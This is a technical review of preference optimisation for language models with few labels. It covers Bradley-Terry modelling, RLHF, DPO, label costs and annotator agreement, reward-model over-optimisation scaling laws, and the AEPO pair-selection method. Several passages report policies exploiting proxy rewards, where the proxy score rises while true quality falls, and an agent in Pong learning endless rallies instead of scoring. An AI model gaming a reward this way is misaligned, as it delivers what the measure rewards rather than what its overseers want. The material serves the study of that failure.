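# Preference optimisation with few human labels: methods, evidence and trade-offs

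## What a preference label teaches and what it costs

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which developers tune a model on judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. It normally follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example responses. A preference label records one such judgement, and the annotator is whoever supplies it. For years annotators were paid people, but now they are often other language models. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

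Comparisons became popular because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a perfect one. Collecting hundreds of thousands of them is still slow and expensive, and much research now tries to reach the same result with fewer. Whether a given saving is real depends partly on what a single label contributes.

### From one choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. Training uses only the prompt, the two answers and which one won, so nobody can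 tell from this data whether the user cared about the right name, the caution or the extra length.

To learn from such a choice, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score and ties the chance of winning to the gap between the scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2.2 gives 90% and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing because only the gap matters, so comparisons can't be used to measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. The assumption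 can describe averages well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked score gaps against crowdworkers' choices. Models trained only on helpfulness labels closely predicted the frequencies of those choices, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly under-confident.

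Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the label in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, to maximise the probability of the recorded choices under the formula above. For the South African pair, this raises the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's. Because the score depends on features that other texts share, the same update also changes the scores of unlabelled answers. In the second step, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by a constant β, keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Without the penalty, training can lead to over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

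Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective of RLHF has a known best solution: the starting model's probability for each response, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turned round, that equation expresses the score r as β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt and the awkward term cancels. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss for one label is

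L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

The winning response is y_w and the losing response is y_l. The policy being trained assigns response y the probability π(y|x), and the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, assigns it π_ref(y|x). Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered that response's probability, and β sets how much these probabilities must change to produce a given score gap. Training minimises the average of L over all labels.

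At the start, the policy equals the reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and halves that of the Zuma answer. With β at 0.1, the implied chance that a person prefers Ramaphosa rises only from 50% to 53%, and the loss falls only to 0.63, so the pair continues to change the policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that pairs have the strongest effect when the policy still orders them wrongly, and that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

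A reward model can score any number of new responses without more labels, whereas DPO in its basic form learns only from the labelled pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward model can have the advantage when labels are scarce, but the gap need not be large. In *AlpacaFarm*, a test bench for these methods, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, which uses a reward model, and with DPO, in a simulation where language models served as both annotator and judge. Both methods reached a win rate of 46.8%, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference model's.

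### How much one label tells

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one label's Fisher information about the score gap between two responses is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 would therefore take labels from roughly 16 people for the even pair, 44 for the 90:10 pair and 400 for the 99:1 pair.

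The slope of the sigmoid explains the difference. If the true gap grows from 0 to 0.2, the share of people who choose the first response rises from 50% to 55%, which a poll of reasonable size can detect. If the gap grows from 4.6 to 4.8, the share rises only from 99.0% to 99.2%. Nearly everyone chooses the first response at either gap, so one more answer barely helps distinguish the two.

A single near-tie label is still unreliable, and at p = 0.5 it is a coin flip. Such labels provide information about the size of the gap only when many are combined. The ranking reverses for the direction of the gap, where clear-cut pairs are more informative. If an observer knows the size of the gap but starts with even odds on which response is ahead, one label provides no information at p = 0.5, about 0.53 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.92 bits at p = 0.99, where a full bit would remove all uncertainty. Advice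 to label close pairs is based on the calculation about size, and advice to label clear-cut pairs is based on something more like the calculation about direction. Experiments are needed to show which calculation suits a given training method.

In a reward model that computes its score from features of the text, as Liu and colleagues set out, the information in a label is p(1 − p) multiplied by a term that grows with the difference between the two responses' features. A label on two nearly identical responses therefore provides almost no information, even though p is close to 0.5. The theory favours pairs of very different responses where either could plausibly be preferred. However, p has to be estimated with the current reward model, which the labels are supposed to improve.

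Where the assumptions hold exactly, the gains can be large. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) based a pairing rule on p(1 − p) and tested it on 100 simulated items with known true values. The rule needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to do better. But the test involved no people or language models, and the simulated annotators drew their answers from much the same kind of formula that the rule relies on, with some ties mixed in.

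### Two reasons for a probability near one half

A reward model may predict a 50:50 preference between two responses because it was trained on few labels for similar prompts, so its scores are little better than guesses. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more labels reduce it. The model may also predict 50:50 after training on many labels because people are evenly divided, in which case further labels only confirm the split. If p is the predicted probability that one response is preferred, p(1 − p) is the same in both cases, so a rule that selects pairs for labelling based on p alone may keep spending money on matters of taste. Better rules measure how much the prediction could still change, for example by training several reward models on slightly different samples of the labels and comparing their predictions.

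Real disagreement between annotators is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs labelled by several people, including those in HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for another dataset. Kappa does not distinguish differences in taste from carelessness. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos list three sources of noise: subjective criteria, different weights on the same criteria, and failure to notice a difference. Only the last is a mistake in the ordinary sense.

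Fitting one score to people who disagree can also produce a preference that none of them holds. If six people in ten firmly want a short answer and four firmly want a long one, the short answer's fitted score is about 0.4 higher, which represents a mild preference for short answers. Some researchers give each annotator a reliability factor that stretches or shrinks the gap between scores. This works better for careless annotators than for those who want something different. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the target should be an average, a subgroup's preference or each person's own.

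### The first large test, on games and robots

Asking for labels where the model is unsure is nearly as old as the modern method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without showing them the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually in three to five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. On eight robot tasks, training with 700 labels gave results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 labels, were more mixed, and on Qbert the agent never learned to beat the first level from human labels. Nobody had written a reward function for a backflip, and teaching it took 900 labels and less than an hour.

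To choose the clips, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors on different resamples of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people those on which the predictors disagreed most. In some tasks this method, which they call a crude approximation, performed worse than choosing pairs at random. However, they made that comparison with synthetic labels that a program computed from the true reward (700 per robot task, 5,500 per game), so it leaves open how disagreement-based selection would have performed with human labels. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, and on the games they often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

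In another ablation, all the labels came from the start of training. The predictor then captured only part of the true reward, and in Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The team also adjusted the Bradley-Terry formula for human error, assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, however obvious the pair. On that assumption, lopsided pairs become even less useful for measuring a gap. The information in a 99:1 pair drops from about 0.01 to about 0.0014, while the information in an even pair drops only from 0.25 to 0.20.

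### What labels cost and how far annotators agree

Published prices for human preference labels on text differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because "one label" can mean a click or a whole conversation. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour to choose between two short answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), on building reward models from human and AI labels, reports that fewer than twenty trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated what it would cost to commission data similar to a 2022 collection by dividing its crowdwork bill of at least $60,000 by the number of samples; they bought no human labels themselves. Their price for AI labels covers writing the conversation, writing both responses and 32 votes by a judge model on each pair. *Do We Still Need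 Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives a recent price for a quick judgement on a short text, although its labels are classifications of hate speech in TikTok comments, not preferences.

| Source | One label is | Human price | AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | a choice between two clips | under $0.01, at US minimum wage | none given |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | a choice between two short answers | $0.30 | $0.006 to $0.012 |
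| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025 | a choice between two responses | $0.10 to $0.70 | none given |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | a conversation and a choice | about $1.30 (estimate) | $0.010 for helpfulness, $0.019 for summaries |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026 | a classification of one comment | $0.083 | about $0.001 |

In sources that give both prices, a human label costs about 25 to 130 times as much as an AI label. The top of that range depends heavily on the 2026 estimate's price of $1.30 for a human helpfulness label. At the 30 cents that Dubois and colleagues paid, that ratio would be nearer 30.

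Human preference labels are noisy. Two annotators who answer at random agree half the time. Bai and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, found that its researchers and the crowdworkers it hired agreed on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, which they called poor. Banerjee and colleagues cite this figure as agreement between annotators in general, though it does not compare crowdworkers with one another. In AlpacaFarm, a human annotator matched the majority of three others 66% of the time, and the pool of simulated annotators did so 65% of the time. Two members of Banerjee's team labelled 50 comparisons per task and agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. With only 50 comparisons per task, the true rates could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

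These rates are about what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for moderately close pairs. If each label favoured the higher-scoring response with probability p = 0.755, two people labelling independently would agree 63% of the time. Labels this noisy would be good enough in bulk, but a single label would be weak evidence of which response in a pair scores higher.

### The datasets behind most of the experiments

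Bai and colleagues describe Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, named for "helpful and harmless". Crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The basic portion has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Another 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 of the second kind came from models that filtered their own replies through an early reward model. The last 22,000, all on helpfulness, came from policies that the company retrained roughly every week. *RLTHF* (2025), a later experiment with targeted human labels, reports 161,000 training samples in the dataset. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. Many of the near-ties that are most valuable according to the theory are therefore missing, which leaves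 fewer for a method designed to select them.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* from 63,967 prompts, with four responses to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4, rather than people, scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yield 340,025 pairs, nearly three times the 118,263 in the largest human-labelled set in their comparison. If a method needs fewer of UltraFeedback's original labels, it needs fewer GPT-4 judgements, but it may not need fewer human ones.

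AlpacaFarm is much smaller, with 10,000 prompts for preference labels, but it has both human and simulated labels. Human labels for the whole set cost $3,000. Dubois and colleagues produced the simulated labels with 13 combinations of model and prompt and flipped a quarter of those labels, because a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator did not reproduce the over-optimisation they saw with human labels.

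### Four questions to ask of a claimed saving

Simulated annotators are often more consistent than people. On Dubois and colleagues' measure, a single human label differed from the majority of three at a rate of 0.35, compared with 0.1 for a label from GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. A method that works well with simulated labels may therefore need more labels when people provide them.

Who judges the results matters as much. When people did both the annotating and the judging, the PPO-trained model in AlpacaFarm had a win rate of 55.1% and ChatGPT had 52.9%. When simulated annotators did both, ChatGPT led by 61.4% to 46.8%.

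The natural baseline for a rule that selects what to label is random selection with the same number of labels and equally careful tuning. Beating the untrained model shows only that labels help. The disagreement rule did poorly against random selection in 2017.

Christiano and colleagues put the computing for one Atari run at about $25 and 5,000 labels at about $36, so halving the labels would have cut the total cost by less than a third. Replacing human labels can also make the model worse. When Dubois and colleagues trained with GPT-4 as the annotator instead of people, the win rate with human judges fell from 55% to 50%.

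## What happens when labels are cut and nothing else changes

The simplest way to reduce labelling is to collect fewer labels and train as before. A cleverer method is worth using only if it does better than that, so it helps to know how fast quality falls as the number of labels falls. Finding out takes many training runs on label sets of different sizes and a reliable measure of quality for each trained model. Most researchers who have tried it used a large reward model in place of people.

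### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set up the experiment that later work builds on, using GPT-3-generation models at OpenAI. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always in favour of the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

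They optimised using either PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described above, or best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and selects the one with the highest proxy score.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked a sentence about tornadoes and swirling debris. The proxy score of the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the gold model also gave some odd scores. When the proxy chose from 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

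With the proxy's size held at 12 million parameters, more labels led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 labels, however, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Proxies trained on 2,000 labels reached a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for a constant 50:50 guess. A model would get a loss of 0.686 by giving the preferred answer a 50.4% chance every time. With 8,000 labels the loss was 0.655, equivalent to 52%. Going over the same 2,000 labels four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, so the proxies were limited by the number of labels rather than by training steps.

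Larger proxies needed about as many labels as small ones to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of the set-up. Still, a pilot study with 1,000 labels could fall below the threshold and make a sound method look useless.

### Where true quality peaks

To describe over-optimisation with a curve, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the policy. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the optimised policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. They defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that these formulas fitted the gold score R:

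Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The starting model scores zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Roughly, α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

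The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, it is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. The coefficients in this table are illustrative, not measured. In each pair of rows, the second reward model is worse.

| Method | α | β | KL divergence at the peak | True gain at the peak | True gain at the better model's peak distance |
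|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, better reward model | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6.3 (n ≈ 1,400) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n, worse reward model | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 (n ≈ 15) | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Reinforcement learning, better reward model | 1.0 | 0.4 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning, worse reward model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

A developer who cuts the labels and keeps the old training settings can therefore end up with a lower peak and optimise past it. In the best-of-n example, choosing from 15 answers with the worse reward model keeps 43% of the original gain, but choosing from 1,400 keeps only 10%. Beyond roughly 3,300 answers, the selected ones are worse on average than the starting model's ordinary answers. The proxy's score keeps rising, so developers can't use it to detect the decline. To compare label counts fairly, they have to retune how far the optimisation goes at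 each count.

Two kinds of error make the true score lag behind the proxy's score. The first is random noise. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, choosing answers with high scores partly means choosing answers whose noise happened to be high. When the true score and the noise have equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. Noise alone slows progress but never reverses it, at least when both follow a bell curve. For the true score to fall, the proxy has to misjudge answers unlike those in the labelled data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps, and optimisation would produce overlong answers. Gao and colleagues think this second kind of error accounts for most of the decline.

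In their experiments, the KL penalty used in RLHF acted like early stopping, and the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. They suspect that this result depends on the training settings. Fresh labels should help more. If their formula holds, splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. They derived this gain but did not test it.

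DPO overoptimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO-type methods, as judged by GPT-4. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic fit.

### How slowly quality grows with the label count

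Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, went back to that gap with newer models. They began with a deliberately simple theory in which every possible response has a true quality drawn independently from a bell curve. M labels can involve at most 2M responses, so the best that anyone can do with them is to pick the best of those that suit the prompt. The gain over the starting model then has a ceiling:

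gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9 and the best of a million about 4.9. The formula implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the label count.

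In the experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs. Proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 labels and the full set, and the team recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M), where M is the number of labels, explained 99% of the variation in that score, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Using log M instead of √(log M) worked about as well for that proxy and slightly worse for the larger two.

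The fitted curve is so flat that halving the number of labels from 300,000 loses only about a tenth of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 labels. Cutting them to 30,000 loses a third, and around 10,300 labels are enough for half of the improvement. A method that matches a 300,000-label result with 150,000 labels has therefore closed only a small gap in quality. The flatness also means that a modest improvement in quality can be reported as a very large reduction in labels.

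The general shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact figures. Aouad and colleagues added labels by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The curve may therefore partly measure the value of new prompts. They also used gold scores to find each peak, which a developer without a gold model can't do. When they added enough noise to change a third of the labels, the shape held but the fit was looser. None of the labels came from people, and the team selected or reweighted finished answers without training a policy. The theory assumes that pairs are chosen without any knowledge of their quality, so it sets no limit on methods that choose pairs as the labels come in.

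Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies with a fixed reward model on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward climbed steadily, while scores on maths and coding tests rose early and then levelled off. This widely cited result shows small returns from extra prompts, which need no new preference labels at that stage because the reward model scores the answers. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise found that performance fell when its training used a larger share of newly collected prompts. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, cite Hou and colleagues as evidence that more preference data hardly helps, but Hou and colleagues did not test that. The 2026 paper's own offline curve does show slow gains up to 200,000 simulated labels.

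Hou and colleagues found that adding training data for the reward model kept helping. They either used all 11,000 maths questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40, or kept 40 solutions per question and used an eighth or more of the questions. For a training set of a given size, more questions worked better than more solutions per question, and the benefit of extra questions was close to linear. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which is much less disputed than which answer someone prefers.

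Even a clearly better reward model may improve the policy only a little. In the same experiments, ordinary PPO raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n sampling gained considerably more from the same reward models. The Aouad curve, which is based on selection, could therefore overstate how much additional labels improve a trained policy.

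The quality of the added pairs matters too. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, whereas adding curated pairs brought steady gains. How much extra labels help can also depend on how the reward model learns from them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) trained reward models on 5,000 to 40,000 simulated labels and found that ordinary classifiers improved more consistently with extra labels than Bradley-Terry models did. The Bradley-Terry models performed better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

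### More pairs or more votes on each pair

Someone with a fixed number of labels can spread them over many pairs or collect several votes on each. Suppose annotators are right 75% of the time, which is consistent with the 63% agreement reported earlier. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right with probability 0.75³ + 3 · 0.75² · 0.25, or about 84%.

With 12,000 votes, collecting one vote per pair gives 9,000 correct labels and 3,000 wrong ones. Collecting three votes per pair and taking the majority gives 3,375 correct and 625 wrong. Measured in bits, as in the earlier calculation about direction, the single votes carry about 2,260 bits in total and the majority labels about 1,500. The total is lower with three votes because the two extra votes make a label more reliable only when all three agree. When they split two to one, which happens 56% of the time, the winner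 is 75% likely to be right, the same as after a single vote.

This calculation favours more pairs, as long as the model can average out the errors across them. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proved for its own training algorithm that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times when the workers' accuracy exceeds a threshold.

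*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways of using 12,000 votes on each of four tasks, including spotting offensive posts and answering questions about news articles. It drew the votes from real annotators' labels. Labelling 12,000 examples once beat labelling 4,000 examples three times on every task and with all three models tested. The average margin was 1.1 points for offensive posts and 1.8 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing the single labels on all 12,000 examples with the datasets' best available labels, which take three to five votes each, added less than a point on either task.

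As a compromise, they also labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and bought two more votes on each of the 1,000 examples that the model fitted worst. Scores rose from 81.5 to 81.6 on offensive posts and from 58.7 to 59.1 on sentence pairs. A method that used no extra votes and instead modelled the annotators' typical mistakes reached 81.8 and 59.2, so these results give little reason to buy the extra votes.

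Whether to pay for better annotators is a separate question, and the answer depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents and averaged results over five classification tasks with two possible answers. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture between $256 and $1,024, and only good labels above that. This fits the flat curves above. Once there are plenty of examples, another one adds little, and errors in the existing labels matter more.

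All these tests used questions with an accepted answer. With preference pairs, a majority vote may erase a real difference in taste. Keeping every vote as a separate training example doesn't necessarily solve this. *Diverging Preferences* tried both approaches and found that the resulting reward models could favour one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed.

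## Choosing which responses to show annotators: the AEPO experiment

A language model can easily write a hundred answers to a prompt, but an annotator usually sees only two of them, often picked at random. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) tested whether choosing the two more carefully makes the same number of labels more useful. They wanted a method that works with human annotators, because AI annotators have biases of their own. Their method, Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization (AEPO), chooses the pair by comparing the answers only with one another, so the choice needs no labels. Jinnai and Honda (2025) published an extended version, *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*, with the same main results and several more tests.

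### How AEPO picks a pair

The model first generates N responses to each prompt, up to 128 in the experiments. A small language model then converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity u(y, y′) of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Each response gets a typicality score, which is roughly its average similarity to the others:

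t(y) = (1/N) · Σ u(y, y′), summed over all the other responses y′

AEPO then picks the pair with the highest value of

t(y₁) + t(y₂) − λ · u(y₁, y₂)

The first two terms favour responses that resemble the rest of the batch. The last term penalises pairs whose two responses resemble each other, and the developer sets its weight, λ. With 128 responses there are 8,128 possible pairs, and AEPO checks them all. An annotator labels the highest-scoring pair, and DPO trains the policy on the labels.

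Suppose a user asks how to fall asleep faster and the model writes four answers. A and B both recommend a regular bedtime, in nearly the same words. C suggests seeing a doctor, and D describes a breathing exercise. The similarities in this table are invented. A's typicality is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.425. The same calculation gives 0.45 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.275 for D.

| Pair | Similarity | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
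|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.875 | −0.025 | −0.925 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| A and D | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.200 | −0.300 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.200 | −0.300 |
| B and D | 0.4 | 0.725 | 0.325 | −0.075 |
| C and D | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.325 | 0.125 |

With λ at 0, AEPO picks A and B, which are so similar that the policy would learn almost nothing from a label on them. With λ at 1, it picks A and C, the usual advice and an alternative. With λ at 2, it picks C and D, so the annotator never sees the advice the model gives most often.

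In a large batch, replacing one response in a pair with another that is 0.1 less similar to every other response lowers the pair's typicality by about 0.1 and its penalty by 0.1 · λ. AEPO therefore tends to select typical responses when λ is below 1 and unusual ones when λ is above 1.

Earlier advice was to label pairs of very different responses where either could win. AEPO looks for differences but doesn't try to find evenly matched pairs, which would take a reward model. Because its choice of pairs doesn't depend on the current policy's weaknesses, other models can train on the same pairs. Jinnai and Honda used pairs of Mistral's answers to train Dolly, an older 3-billion-parameter model. AEPO with λ at 1 reached a win rate of 54.0% over Dolly before this training, compared with 52.1% for the best random pairs.

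### West-of-N and the cost of covering fewer prompts

The main alternative to AEPO is West-of-N, in which an annotator rates all N responses to a prompt and the policy trains on the best and worst as a pair. These pairs usually have a clear winner, but each one requires N ratings. With 20,000 ratings, a developer can cover 10,000 prompts with two responses each, 5,000 prompts with four, or about 156 prompts with 128.

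Jinnai and Honda count one annotation per rated response. That suits a reward model, which scores responses one at a time, but people who compare two responses at a time would have more work. Even without mistakes, they would need about 1.5N − 2 comparisons to find the best and worst of N responses, which is 1 comparison for 2 responses, 4 for 4, 10 for 8 and 190 for 128. The experiment's counting method therefore makes West-of-N look more efficient than it would be with these annotators.

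Researchers disagree on whether to spend a limited budget on more prompts or on more responses per prompt. Song, Yu and colleagues found in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* that more responses to fewer prompts worked better. In the maths experiments described earlier, Hou and colleagues found that a reward model learned more from extra questions than from extra solutions to the same questions. The studies used different tasks and different ranges of responses per prompt, and going from two responses to four is a very different trade-off from going to 128.

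West-of-N with 128 responses also discards most of its annotations, because it rates 128 responses per prompt and keeps only one pair. At the same annotation budget as the other methods, it trains on about 156 pairs. Under the training settings that Jinnai and Honda list, three passes over the data in batches of four, it gets roughly 120 training steps, compared with about 7,500 for a method that covers every prompt. If it does badly, too little training could be part of the reason.

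### Results on AlpacaFarm

The main test used AlpacaFarm's prompts and a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. The open-source reward model OASST supplied all the ratings in place of people. A second reward model, Eurus, scored each trained model's answers against the starting model's, and a third, PairRM, provided a further evaluation. The win rates are averages over three runs.

| Method | Prompts covered | Ratings per prompt | Win rate (Eurus) | Win rate (PairRM) |
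|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | all | 2 | 57.1% | 55.5% |
| AEPO, λ = 0 | all | 2 | 55.3% | 54.9% |
| AEPO, λ = 0.5 | all | 2 | 60.3% | 56.4% |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | all | 2 | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| AEPO, λ = 2 | all | 2 | 59.8% | 57.4% |
| West-of-N, N = 4 | half | 4 | 58.2% | 56.6% |
| West-of-N, N = 128 | 1 in 64 | 128 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| West-of-N, N = 128, with 64 times the ratings | all | 128 | 67.3% | 64.2% |

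With Eurus as the judge, AEPO at λ = 1 closed about a third of the gap between random pairs and full labelling (3.2 of 10.2 points). With PairRM as the judge, it closed about a sixth (1.4 of 8.6 points). The random pairs in the table came from the same sampling setting as AEPO's candidates. Another setting raised the random result to 57.9%, which would reduce the share of the gap closed under Eurus to about a quarter.

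Full labelling also uses more ratings than a baseline needs. In a single run that covered every prompt, West-of-N reached 67.2% with eight ratings per prompt, about the same as with 128. With four, it reached 61.4%, slightly more than AEPO reached with two. AEPO therefore saved somewhat less than half of the ratings as measured by Eurus, and even less as measured by PairRM, which scored the four-rating run at 59.3%. The saving is modest, but AEPO does not require annotators to do anything new.

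With Eurus as the judge, two other rules that need no labels did about as well as choosing responses at random. One chose responses so that no candidate was far from a chosen one, and reached 57.7%. The other paired the model's most and least probable responses, and reached 57.9%.

AEPO's lead over West-of-N is less secure than its lead over random pairs. All the runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The main results used matrices of rank 64. When Jinnai and Honda raised the rank to 128, in a single run per method, AEPO at λ = 1 reached 63.6%, West-of-N with four responses 63.7%, and random pairs 58.0% to 60.6%. With PairRM as the judge, West-of-N was ahead by about a point.

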